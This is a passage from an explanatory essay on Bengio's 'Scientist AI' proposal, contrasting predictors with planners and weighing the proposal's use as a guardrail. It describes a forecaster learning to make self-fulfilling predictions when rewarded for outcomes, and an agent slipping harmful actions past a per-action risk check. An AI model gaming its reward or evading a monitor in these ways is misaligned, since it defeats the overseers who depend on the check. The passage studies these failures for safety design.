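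The formula contains *P* but no *U*, so the predictor by itself has no basis for ranking one answer above another. Someone who uses it to choose actions has to add that ranking. For example, a hospital could ask how likely a patient is to survive under each of 50 treatments and then give the treatment with the highest probability. The hospital's rule for choosing is an evaluator. If the hospital asked which treatment was cheapest instead, the same predictor would serve a different goal. If a program asked the questions and acted on the answers automatically, the whole system would be a planner, even though the predictor inside it hadn't changed.

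If a system only answers questions, its users can decide what it should learn, but a system that designs its own experiments needs a goal, such as Plan2Explore's goal of reducing its uncertainty. People could limit that goal by approving each experiment themselves, but this would slow the research.

The training method could also introduce a goal less explicitly. A forecast that a bank will fail may cause the failure by leading customers to withdraw their money. If developers rewarded a system whenever its published forecasts came true, it could learn to make forecasts that bring about the events they predict. Bengio's group wants to train the system to match the probabilities that the evidence supports, rather than reward it for what happens after it answers. Developers could also ask the system what would happen if nobody saw its forecast.

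Using Scientist AI only as a guardrail keeps it from choosing the agent's actions, but somebody still has to define harm and decide how much risk is acceptable. Defining harm brings back the pointers problem, because the definition has to refer to something in the predictor's theories. The agent behind the guardrail keeps its own goal, and a capable agent could search for harmful actions whose risk the predictor underestimates. Even accurate predictions wouldn't be enough if the guardrail checked actions one at a time. An agent that took 100 actions, each with an independent 0.9% chance of causing harm, would pass every check under a 1% limit and still have about a 60% chance of causing harm at least once. The guardrail would have to check the total risk of whole plans to prevent this.
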